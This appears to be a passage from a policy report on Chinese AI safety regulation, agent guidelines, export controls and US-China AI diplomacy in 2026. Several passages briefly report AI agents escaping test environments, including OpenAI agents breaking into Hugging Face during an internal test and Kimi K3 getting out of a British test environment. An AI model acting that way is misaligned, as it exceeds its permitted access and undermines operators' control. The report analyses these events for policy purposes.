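Chinese institutions have some ability to run such checks. Singer and colleagues name three that have evaluated models for safety: the Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. Their tests range from checking for answers that embarrass the state to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality is sometimes unclear. Beijing could add tests like these to the existing registry without setting up a new agency, so their absence seems to reflect its priorities more than any practical obstacle.

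Chinese regulators may also oversee AI companies outside the public rules. ChinaTalk notes that developers talk regularly and informally with regulators, and that a company with an unusually dangerous model would probably ask for approval before releasing it, for fear of a crackdown afterwards. Outsiders would not see these talks, so when a powerful model comes out without visible scrutiny, officials may have ignored it, or they may have reviewed it privately and been satisfied.

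### The rules for agents

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that phone assistants and cloud-based agents were spreading quickly, and that their autonomy and broad permissions created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". According to a Reuters explainer carried by NDTV, the guidelines state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

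The same official described the guidelines as a way to carry out the AI+ plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) likewise lists industry adoption alongside security and technical standards, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) mentions both regulation and development in its headline. A government that wants most people to use agents within two years has a good reason to stop agents from emptying users' bank accounts, whatever it thinks about AGI.

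The planned safety standard would have more legal force. On 28 July, Xinhua republished a report that the national standards authority had approved a project called *Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications*. The CAC is in charge, and the lead drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and CNCERT. They are supposed to turn broad red lines into requirements that laboratories can test, which would give regulators a legal basis for deciding which agents may enter the market. The Standard reported in September that drafting was still under way, and no public draft seems to have appeared since.

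One risk the standard targets is "intent deviation" (意图偏离), in which an agent does something other than what its user meant. A test for this would be a simple alignment test, even if the drafters are thinking of minor errors such as booking the wrong flight. Some Chinese experts are considering worse cases. At a security conference that summer, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, said that agents had extended the danger from "technical failure" to "decision loss of control", according to the newspaper Economic Daily. He wanted stricter management for high-risk agents and clear responsibility at each stage, including research and development.

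The planned standard would cover only products and services for the public. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal security test. If a Chinese company's agents did the same in such a test, the standard would apparently not apply to them, just as the 2023 rules do not apply to unreleased models.

Two narrower measures are further along. In June the market regulator announced seven national standards for how AI agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. It plans to make the standards on identity codes mandatory, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. These codes would help investigators find out whose agent caused damage.

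In November MIIT published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. According to the technology site Yesky, makers must verify that the agent works properly with the device in the tests required before network access, and have the product assessed for fraud risks. Before sending out an upgraded agent, a company must give the ministry a plan covering the timing, the number of users and the data protections. It reports back after the upgrade, and experts assess the result before the full service can begin. This is a staged release with an official review, and complying causes some delay. The review covers fraud and leaks, but officials could use the same procedure to check for other misbehaviour.

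### From access limits to a draft export ban

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's summary, future models might be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". Only a bar on public release would also keep a dangerous model away from Chinese criminals.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. If this draft grew out of the July discussions, it covers only the foreign half of what was discussed, because an export rule does not stop anyone from releasing a model in China.

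According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for 17. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the ban would include AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ban would also include high-performance agents for use in those same settings and models trained on what China calls "core data". Akin says AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, presumably because defenders also use it.

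A licence would also be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its parameters and source code, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares these conditions with existing Chinese models. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so no model met the computing condition in October. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The two measures give different results because Chinese companies, short of chips, often build very large models that use only a small part of their network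 for each task. The parameter count is better at identifying such models, but a developer can stay just below 2 trillion. The top-ten condition is vague, and it could cover a fairly weak but very popular model because the draft counts usage as one of the measures.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two law firm notes from early December still treat the additions as proposals: Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

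The duty to register exports, by contrast, took effect on the day of the announcement. A company must now notify the Ministry of Commerce before it sells or licenses any of the 40 technologies abroad, or lets a foreigner take control of them. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a stopgap in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It thinks the ministry is collecting data to decide what to license.

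### Is the export ban about safety?

The Ministry of Commerce presents China's proposed export controls on AI technology as a safety measure. In a statement republished by IT之家, its spokesperson said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code tools against sensitive systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the spokesperson warned of a threat to "the shared security of humanity".

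This is believable for some items. A ban on exporting automated hacking tools makes sense for any government that expects them to be used against its own networks. The biomedical part of the draft would also ban the export of techniques for gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. That is a catastrophic risk, although it doesn't involve AI.

Most of the list is harder to explain this way. It covers chip design, software for translating China's minority languages and the manufacture of advanced solar cells. A commentary in HK01, which approves of the draft, says that China has moved from worrying about foreign chokepoints to protecting its own assets (护家底), and now has leverage of its own against the United States. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) similarly interprets the non-AI items as a search for new leverage now that other countries are trying to end their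 dependence on Chinese rare earths. An analyst quoted in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* sees the draft as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty.

The exemptions help distinguish these motives. Technology that a company has already made public falls outside the controls, and the ministry promises almost immediate approval for open-source releases that would otherwise need a licence. An open release is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse, so a regulator worried about misuse would want to examine it most carefully. ChinaTalk points out that the draft encourages companies to rush to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

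Another exemption is more sensible for safety. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an online service, which keeps the model on the developer's computers and lets the developer refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusive customers. But this exemption also suits a government that mainly wants to earn money from foreign users without giving them the technology, so it doesn't show whether the restriction is motivated by safety.

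The ban on hacking tools therefore looks like a genuine security measure, while the thresholds for large models seem meant mostly to protect a national asset. Chinese officials may see little difference between these aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

China's past enforcement also suggests that ownership is the priority. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the authorities blocked the deal and ordered the companies to undo it a little over two weeks before the May guidelines on agents. There is no comparable public case of a Chinese regulator stopping a model because people might lose control of it.

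The export draft shows that Beijing will accept some commercial harm, though its motive may be to keep the technology for itself rather than to reduce catastrophic risk. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the licensing threshold, and that Chinese companies are increasingly looking for customers abroad.

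### What the companies did

Chinese companies became visibly more careful with cyber abilities between July and November 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July with no sign of close official scrutiny, and in August the model got out of the British test environment. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that, according to researchers, the test showed the model lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot scaled down the offensive cyber abilities of its next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

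Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement without any visible special precautions. But before it published the parameters of GLM-5.3 in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. This resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing on a smaller scale, except that Z.ai then let anyone download the model.

Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Alibaba also reduced the offensive abilities of its latest models, and it kept the parameters of its newest flagship Qwen model private. Ding and Anderson add that several of these models became better at defence.

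Z.ai's review came two months before the October draft, so the draft did not cause it. The draft may explain more of what Tencent and Moonshot did, because a model that is poor at writing malicious code would not meet the definition of a banned export. Tencent released Hy4 less than three weeks after the draft appeared, which is little time to redesign a model. But the Ministry of Commerce says it consulted the main companies beforehand, so they probably knew roughly what the draft would contain.

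Alibaba's decision to withhold its model's parameters is easier to explain by profit. Customers who can't download a model have to pay Alibaba or its partners to use it. In July, three months before the draft export rules, ChinaTalk cited Qwen as an example of a closed model and noted that Chinese developers had begun to close their models to make money. The draft promised quick approval for open releases, so it would have given Alibaba little reason to withhold the parameters, although a cautious company might not want to rely on a promise in a draft.

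Safety is most plausible as a motive at Z.ai and perhaps at Tencent. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Tencent acted on the cyber risk. The reported changes at Chinese companies all concern cyberattacks, not models' knowledge of biology.

Developers can also have a commercial reason to be cautious about hacking. In October the American security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Such publicity could put off the foreign companies and cloud platforms that Z.ai and others want as customers. Legitimate customers lose little when a model becomes worse at attacking networks, so these measures probably cost the developers much less than delaying or cancelling a release would.

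How much protection they give depends on the method. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. People who download a model can retrain it on the missing material. A developer might also keep a stronger version for itself, and outsiders couldn't tell by examining the public model.

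These changes slightly reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. A system would need many of the same skills as a hacker to escape its test environment, so a model with fewer of them is easier to contain. Nobody at the companies appears to have given this as the reason for the changes.

### Voluntary commitments

The safety commitments that Chinese companies made around the time of DeepSeek-R1 largely followed a foreign example. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba and Douyin, announced a newer pact of eight self-imposed measures for AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The signatories promise to assess risks, monitor agents while they run, install circuit breakers that stop an agent when it behaves abnormally, and give users final control over important matters.

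An operator would want a circuit breaker during a loss of control. But the pact mentions loss of control alongside privacy leaks, and many of its other promises concern making agents from different companies work together. It also commits the companies to little beyond what the government had already asked of them in its May guidelines. Its main use may be to give the drafters of the mandatory standard measures that large companies have already agreed to take.

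### The safety association

CnAISDA is more interested in catastrophic risk than most of the bodies that write China's AI rules. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The government backed a network of existing institutions rather than choosing one group. The network launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, and its listed address and telephone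 number are at Tsinghua University.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself. One of its members, CCID, a research centre under MIIT, has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest CCID may be there to handle administration or to speak for the industry.

They doubt that the government supports the institute out of deep concern about AI safety. A body that attends summits but has no power over Chinese developers lets Beijing take part in international discussions without slowing those developers down. They also see signs that the experts are sincere, and think Xi's warning at the April 2025 Politburo session might reflect the experts' influence. The experts wanted an institute because they were worried, and the government had its own reasons for allowing it.

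The test Singer and colleagues proposed in 2025 was whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments. By late 2026 Xi himself had engaged with the issue, but CnAISDA still had no public role in approving Chinese models.

### Who pays for safety work

Independent researchers could do the testing that the government does not require, but China has few of them, which ChinaTalk attributes to the size and sources of the country's charitable donations. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave two thirds of the American one. A rich individual can fund a strange idea that no company or ministry would support, and AI safety was a strange idea until recently. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors now give $250 million to $600 million a year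 to AI safety.

China has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*'s count, so one or two interested ones could change the situation if the law let them fund independent groups freely. Foreign donors face more obstacles. A 2016 law requires foreign charities to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. One researcher found that many Chinese non-profits got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad before the law and about the same share from Chinese sources afterwards.

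State-backed institutions fill part of the gap, but none of the large ones works mainly on safety. The Shanghai AI Lab comes closest. It produces roughly a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026, but it also develops its own models. ChinaTalk values this work but thinks young researchers in state institutions have too little freedom to choose their questions. They need someone senior to approve a question before they work on it, while young researchers in the West can spend years on one that no government considers important.

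Far more money is available for conventional security. IDC expects the Chinese cybersecurity market to exceed 80 billion yuan in 2026, according to Economic Daily. At the same conference where Zhao spoke, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that Mythos had made finding flaws about a hundred times faster and more than a thousand times cheaper. He concluded that China must build its own tools for the job, which is the kind of product his company sells. There is a ready market in China for defenses against Mythos, but almost none for research into whether a model would resist being shut down.

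### ChinaTalk's forecasts and events since

In June, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of 2026. A month later, four ChinaTalk writers imagined what would happen if Z.ai built such a model, which they called GLM 6.

In the open-release scenario, Z.ai posts GLM 6's parameters online within hours of announcing it. Security researchers soon discover what the model can do. Officials weigh the danger to Chinese networks against the chance to win customers worldwide. They tolerate GLM 6 but then start testing new models for cyber abilities as well as political content.

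In the staged scenario, Z.ai postpones the launch and proposes a joint programme to the CAC. Ministries and state companies such as State Grid use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for ways into foreign ones. Nobody wants to take the blame for releasing it, so the evaluation drags on. Eventually the public gets a weakened open version, and Z.ai sells access to a stronger one.

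In the secret scenario, the CAC changes the registry in September 2026 so that companies must report major updates, assess their own models for catastrophic cyber risks and give the state access. Officials are the first to discover what GLM 6 can do. They keep the full version and let Z.ai publish a weaker one.

The four writers gave different reasons for their estimates:

| Writer | Open | Staged | Secret | Main reasoning |
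|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% | The benefits of openness are diffuse, while the security services would feel the harm directly; but the state has learned that it can't produce such breakthroughs alone |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% | Recent open releases met no visible resistance, but officials were becoming more interested in monitoring |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% | The Party wants developers to have good tools, and the experts who brief it have a stake in the industry |
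| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% | China has a history of secret strategic projects, and a hands-off approach doesn't suit such a cautious state |

The event they forecast had probably not happened by mid-November, when Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Chinese models were reportedly still narrowing the gap with American ones in cyber capabilities. The forecasts can't be scored yet, but some of their details can be compared with what companies and regulators have done.

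The secret scenario included a public update to the registry in September, which does not seem to have happened. Instead, TC260 released the third version of its safety framework that month, which is not binding. In early November, an NDRC official said that the government was speeding up new safety standards for developers and wanted security built in during development. This may later lead to something similar to the registry update.

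Developers' actions match parts of the staged scenario. Z.ai warned organisations before it released GLM-5.3, Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' offensive abilities, and Alibaba sold access to a model without making it available to download. But there is no public evidence of the state's part in the scenario, either that Chinese ministries received full-strength versions first or that the CAC ordered any of these steps.

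The weakened releases make an uncontrolled release of a Mythos-level model somewhat less likely than it looked in July. They are much weaker evidence on whether access will be staged or secret, because the public gets a weakened model in both scenarios. Even if they ruled out the open scenario and favoured neither of the others, the writers' average estimates would rise from 45% to 67% for staged access and from 22.5% to 33% for secrecy. It would still be unclear who holds the full version and what they do with it, and Chinese companies have no obligation to disclose either to the public.

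## Whether American pressure and diplomacy have helped or hindered

China has generally accepted American offers to talk about AI risk and rejected American calls to slow AI down. When the United States has restricted China's access to advanced technology, China has retaliated with trade measures and put more effort into making its own. None of this has produced a known Chinese rule on catastrophic risk, though a September 2026 agreement between the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents could eventually require one.

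### From Bletchley to Geneva

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, but committed to little beyond further cooperation. China signed even though the United States was already limiting chip sales to it.

The first bilateral AI talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Geopolitechs reports that the Americans focused on the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier models. A few months later, the United States did not invite China to a meeting of AI safety institutes it held in San Francisco.

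Joe Biden and Xi had more success on a narrower subject in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written discussion among China specialists, takes this as evidence that limited agreements are possible. The evidence is modest, because neither military was likely to want software to decide when to launch a nuclear weapon.

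Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in safety talks during its first year, but it was the first to raise AI talks with China, at least in public. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Two weeks later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead its side, and the ministry had no information to offer.

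### What the two governments said they had agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The two governments described the results differently, except in September.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and joint work on its development and governance |
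| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and the name "super intelligence" | The same channel and dialogue; "respects" the American choice of name |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the May meeting. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, but did not repeat his point about non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected a broader agenda than in Geneva, including AI's effect on youth employment. He thought discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

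The governments did not fully separate AI safety from trade. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the new dialogue in New York in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. He Lifeng far outranks the officials who went to Geneva, so Beijing had given the subject more political weight. But he is an economic policymaker, and the Americans had complained about a lack of technical expertise. Combining the two sets of talks also makes it easier for either side to bargain with AI safety to get something on tariffs or minerals.

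The September summit followed within days. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the incident channel and scheduled another AI dialogue for November. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the name "super intelligence". The term doesn't indicate what either government expects from the technology, because the Trump administration uses it for all AI.

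The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the vaguest results. Trump told other leaders beforehand that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. After meeting Xi, he said they both considered at least minimal safety measures a good thing. When a reporter asked what those would be, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

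Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The official Chinese account, from Xinhua and quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has only the general language about human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Nobody has explained what human involvement would mean. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is a weaker commitment than the 2024 nuclear pledge.

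### The November dialogue and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, postponed it, or decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was enough for the time being.

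A missed session would matter mainly because the incident channel was unfinished. The White House had not given a starting date or, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, explained which incidents would count or what information each side would share. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

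Paul Triolo, the analyst of Chinese technology policy, describes what a working channel would need in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*:

1. Each government requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each side assigns technical staff to the job, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution.

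He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met Chan's threshold.

Triolo's first step is the most plausible way for diplomacy to change what China requires of its companies. China's AI rules mostly do not cover unreleased models, so a duty to report an escape from an internal test would fill part of that gap. Some people close to the Chinese government seem to want strict terms. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a state-linked social media account, proposed that the November session define serious loss of control and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It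 also called for more countries to have a say. The post does not bind Chinese negotiators, but it at least considered models that escape, whereas Bessent in May had talked about criminals and terrorists getting hold of them.

### The proposal to slow down

The request that China rejected came from a company, and it tied safety to keeping China behind. Qian quotes the key passages of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay in which Dario Amodei made his September proposal. Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", to give them time to develop AI more carefully.

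On this argument, the size of the lead determines how long American companies can slow down before Chinese companies catch up. If American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies keep going at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 16 months. This assumes that Chinese companies would keep their pace without new American models to learn from, which is doubtful. Another ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese laboratories depend on American ones for their idea of what to build next and, to some degree, for models to copy. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would last longer.

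China's foreign ministry and state media dismissed the proposal within two days. According to Channel NewsAsia, China Daily compared the American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would itself increase the risk of losing control. The complaint about exclusion was reasonable, even though it came with accusations of bad faith. China had no part in drafting the proposal, which called for restraint among democracies first.

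Amodei's essay argues for holding China back to gain time for safety, so Chinese readers could see containment in it without misunderstanding him. His Chinese critics think safety is only an excuse. The export controls are the same under either account, which gives a Chinese company that can't buy chips little reason to care which one is true.

Political analysts in Beijing misjudged Dario Amodei's motives, according to ChinaTalk. It reports that they study balance sheets and polls to explain why American executives act as they do, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, its writer told a Chinese man that Amodei thinks democracies must lead in AI because they are better than dictatorships and AI could multiply national power. The man could hardly believe that this was Amodei's whole reasoning.

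ChinaTalk describes furious disappointment among Chinese engineers, who used to feel that they shared ideals with their American colleagues. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer whose blog post went viral, wrote that Anthropic permanently controlling the best AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Several outlets, including state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. The engineers' disappointment may be the proposal's most harmful effect in China, because engineers like Liu would have to do much of the safety work at Chinese companies.

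The American government was not offering a slowdown either. After the September summit Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead. Chinese state media had attributed almost the same motive to Amodei. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their commitment to AI competition makes strong joint action very difficult. Beijing has therefore never had to answer an official American proposal that would slow both countries equally, so its rejection of Amodei's plan is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

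### Chips, rented computers and copied answers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that American chip controls stopped from buying the best Nvidia chips could rent them from data centres in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap, which took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule also covers some data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Data centres already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

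The rule may already be delaying Chinese models. VOA cites Reuters reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was behind schedule and might slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

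American companies have also acted against distillation, in which a developer improves its own model by training it on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked a similar attempt to people associated with Moonshot, which has denied that distillation explains the improvements in Kimi K3. Chan expects these measures to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than the computing rule will. Distillation helps with post-training, when developers refine a model that has already been trained, while a new flagship model first needs long, expensive training on many chips.

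Beijing has retaliated against earlier restrictions, but not consistently. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. It suspended the ban after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. When the new computing rule came out, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. A week later the ministry extended the suspension by two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

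Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that the extension roughly matches the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, and that it leaves China's general licensing requirements in place. Beijing could therefore still retaliate, but the timing seems to depend more on the wider trade relationship than on any single AI restriction. Washington holds back for similar reasons. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen trip, and told reporters it would not be wise to insult China just before arriving.

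There is better evidence that restrictions strengthen China's drive for domestic technology. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as they tried to develop their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, Washington is giving up some of its future influence over Chinese AI for a larger lead now.

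There is little sign that restrictions have made Chinese officials more cautious about catastrophic risk. The delay to GLM-5.5 may give everyone more time to prepare for its capabilities, but Beijing did not choose the delay. Chinese officials also present the restrictions as part of what is wrong with AI governance. On 16 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. According to China News Service, she objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and called AI the common wealth of humanity.

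### How far behind is China?

The published estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Geopolitechs collected most of the estimates below in May 2026. Trump gave his own figure in September.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | DeepSeek V4 against the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Average lag of Chinese models | About 7 months |
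| Dario Amodei | His judgement of how far China is behind Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | His judgement of the general gap | About 6 months |
| Stanford's AI Index | Best American model against best Chinese one, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Share of real programming tasks solved | 79.2% against 78.8% |
| Donald Trump | No stated measure | At least a year, possibly two |

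A small difference in scores can correspond to a long lag in time, especially on a test that the best models from both countries do fairly well on. The gap also varies with the kind of task. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 27.7 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. By the standard formula, users would prefer the American model's answer about 54% of the time. On expert-level tasks the lead was 46.3 points, or about 57%. An ordinary user might barely notice the gap, but it might matter a lot to someone trying to hack a bank.

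These spring estimates are already dated because they came before Kimi K3 and the November computing rule, which should push the gap in opposite directions. They also provide little evidence about models that companies have not released.

Qian asked people in Washington who supported stricter export controls, so that the United States could slow down, how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. She argues that Americans also count China's other strengths, such as electricity and engineering talent, and so feel threatened whatever the models can do. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace the chips it lacks. And of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Qian is right, a longer lead might not bring a slowdown, since the people who want that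 lead could always ask for a few more months.

### Does a larger gap make Beijing more careful?

American controls that hold back Chinese models might also delay Chinese concern about safety. Xiaomeng Lu suggests that officials take safety more seriously as Chinese models approach the frontier. If so, keeping those models weak makes the danger look more distant to Chinese regulators.

The gap could also give Beijing advance warning, because American companies run into problems first. A lag of seven or eight months is about as long as the CAC took to finish its chatbot rules after ChatGPT's release. But some dangers arrive much faster. Within weeks of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, researchers reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment too.

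Advance warning also helps officials only if they know what happened. A Chinese regulator who only reads about an American incident in the news can't tell whether a Chinese model might do the same. An incident channel could help with this without reducing the American lead much, because explaining how a model escaped doesn't require sharing the model. The explanation could still reveal flaws that hackers might use, and Triolo says whether the channel survives would depend on how both sides protect sensitive information.

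### Pressure or technical exchange

Supporters of pressure doubt that Beijing negotiates in good faith. Critics mentioned in the ChinaFile discussion say that China has a long history of being deceptive in arms control and military talks, and would use AI talks to complain about export controls. The Geneva talks went much as these critics would have predicted. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

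Extending the American lead to force China to bargain could make Washington less interested in bargaining. Some Chinese observers already suspect this, and Trump gave them good evidence in September when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Pressure for the sake of safety makes sense only if the leading country uses its lead to be more careful. Amodei and Altman have said they will do so, but Trump has not.

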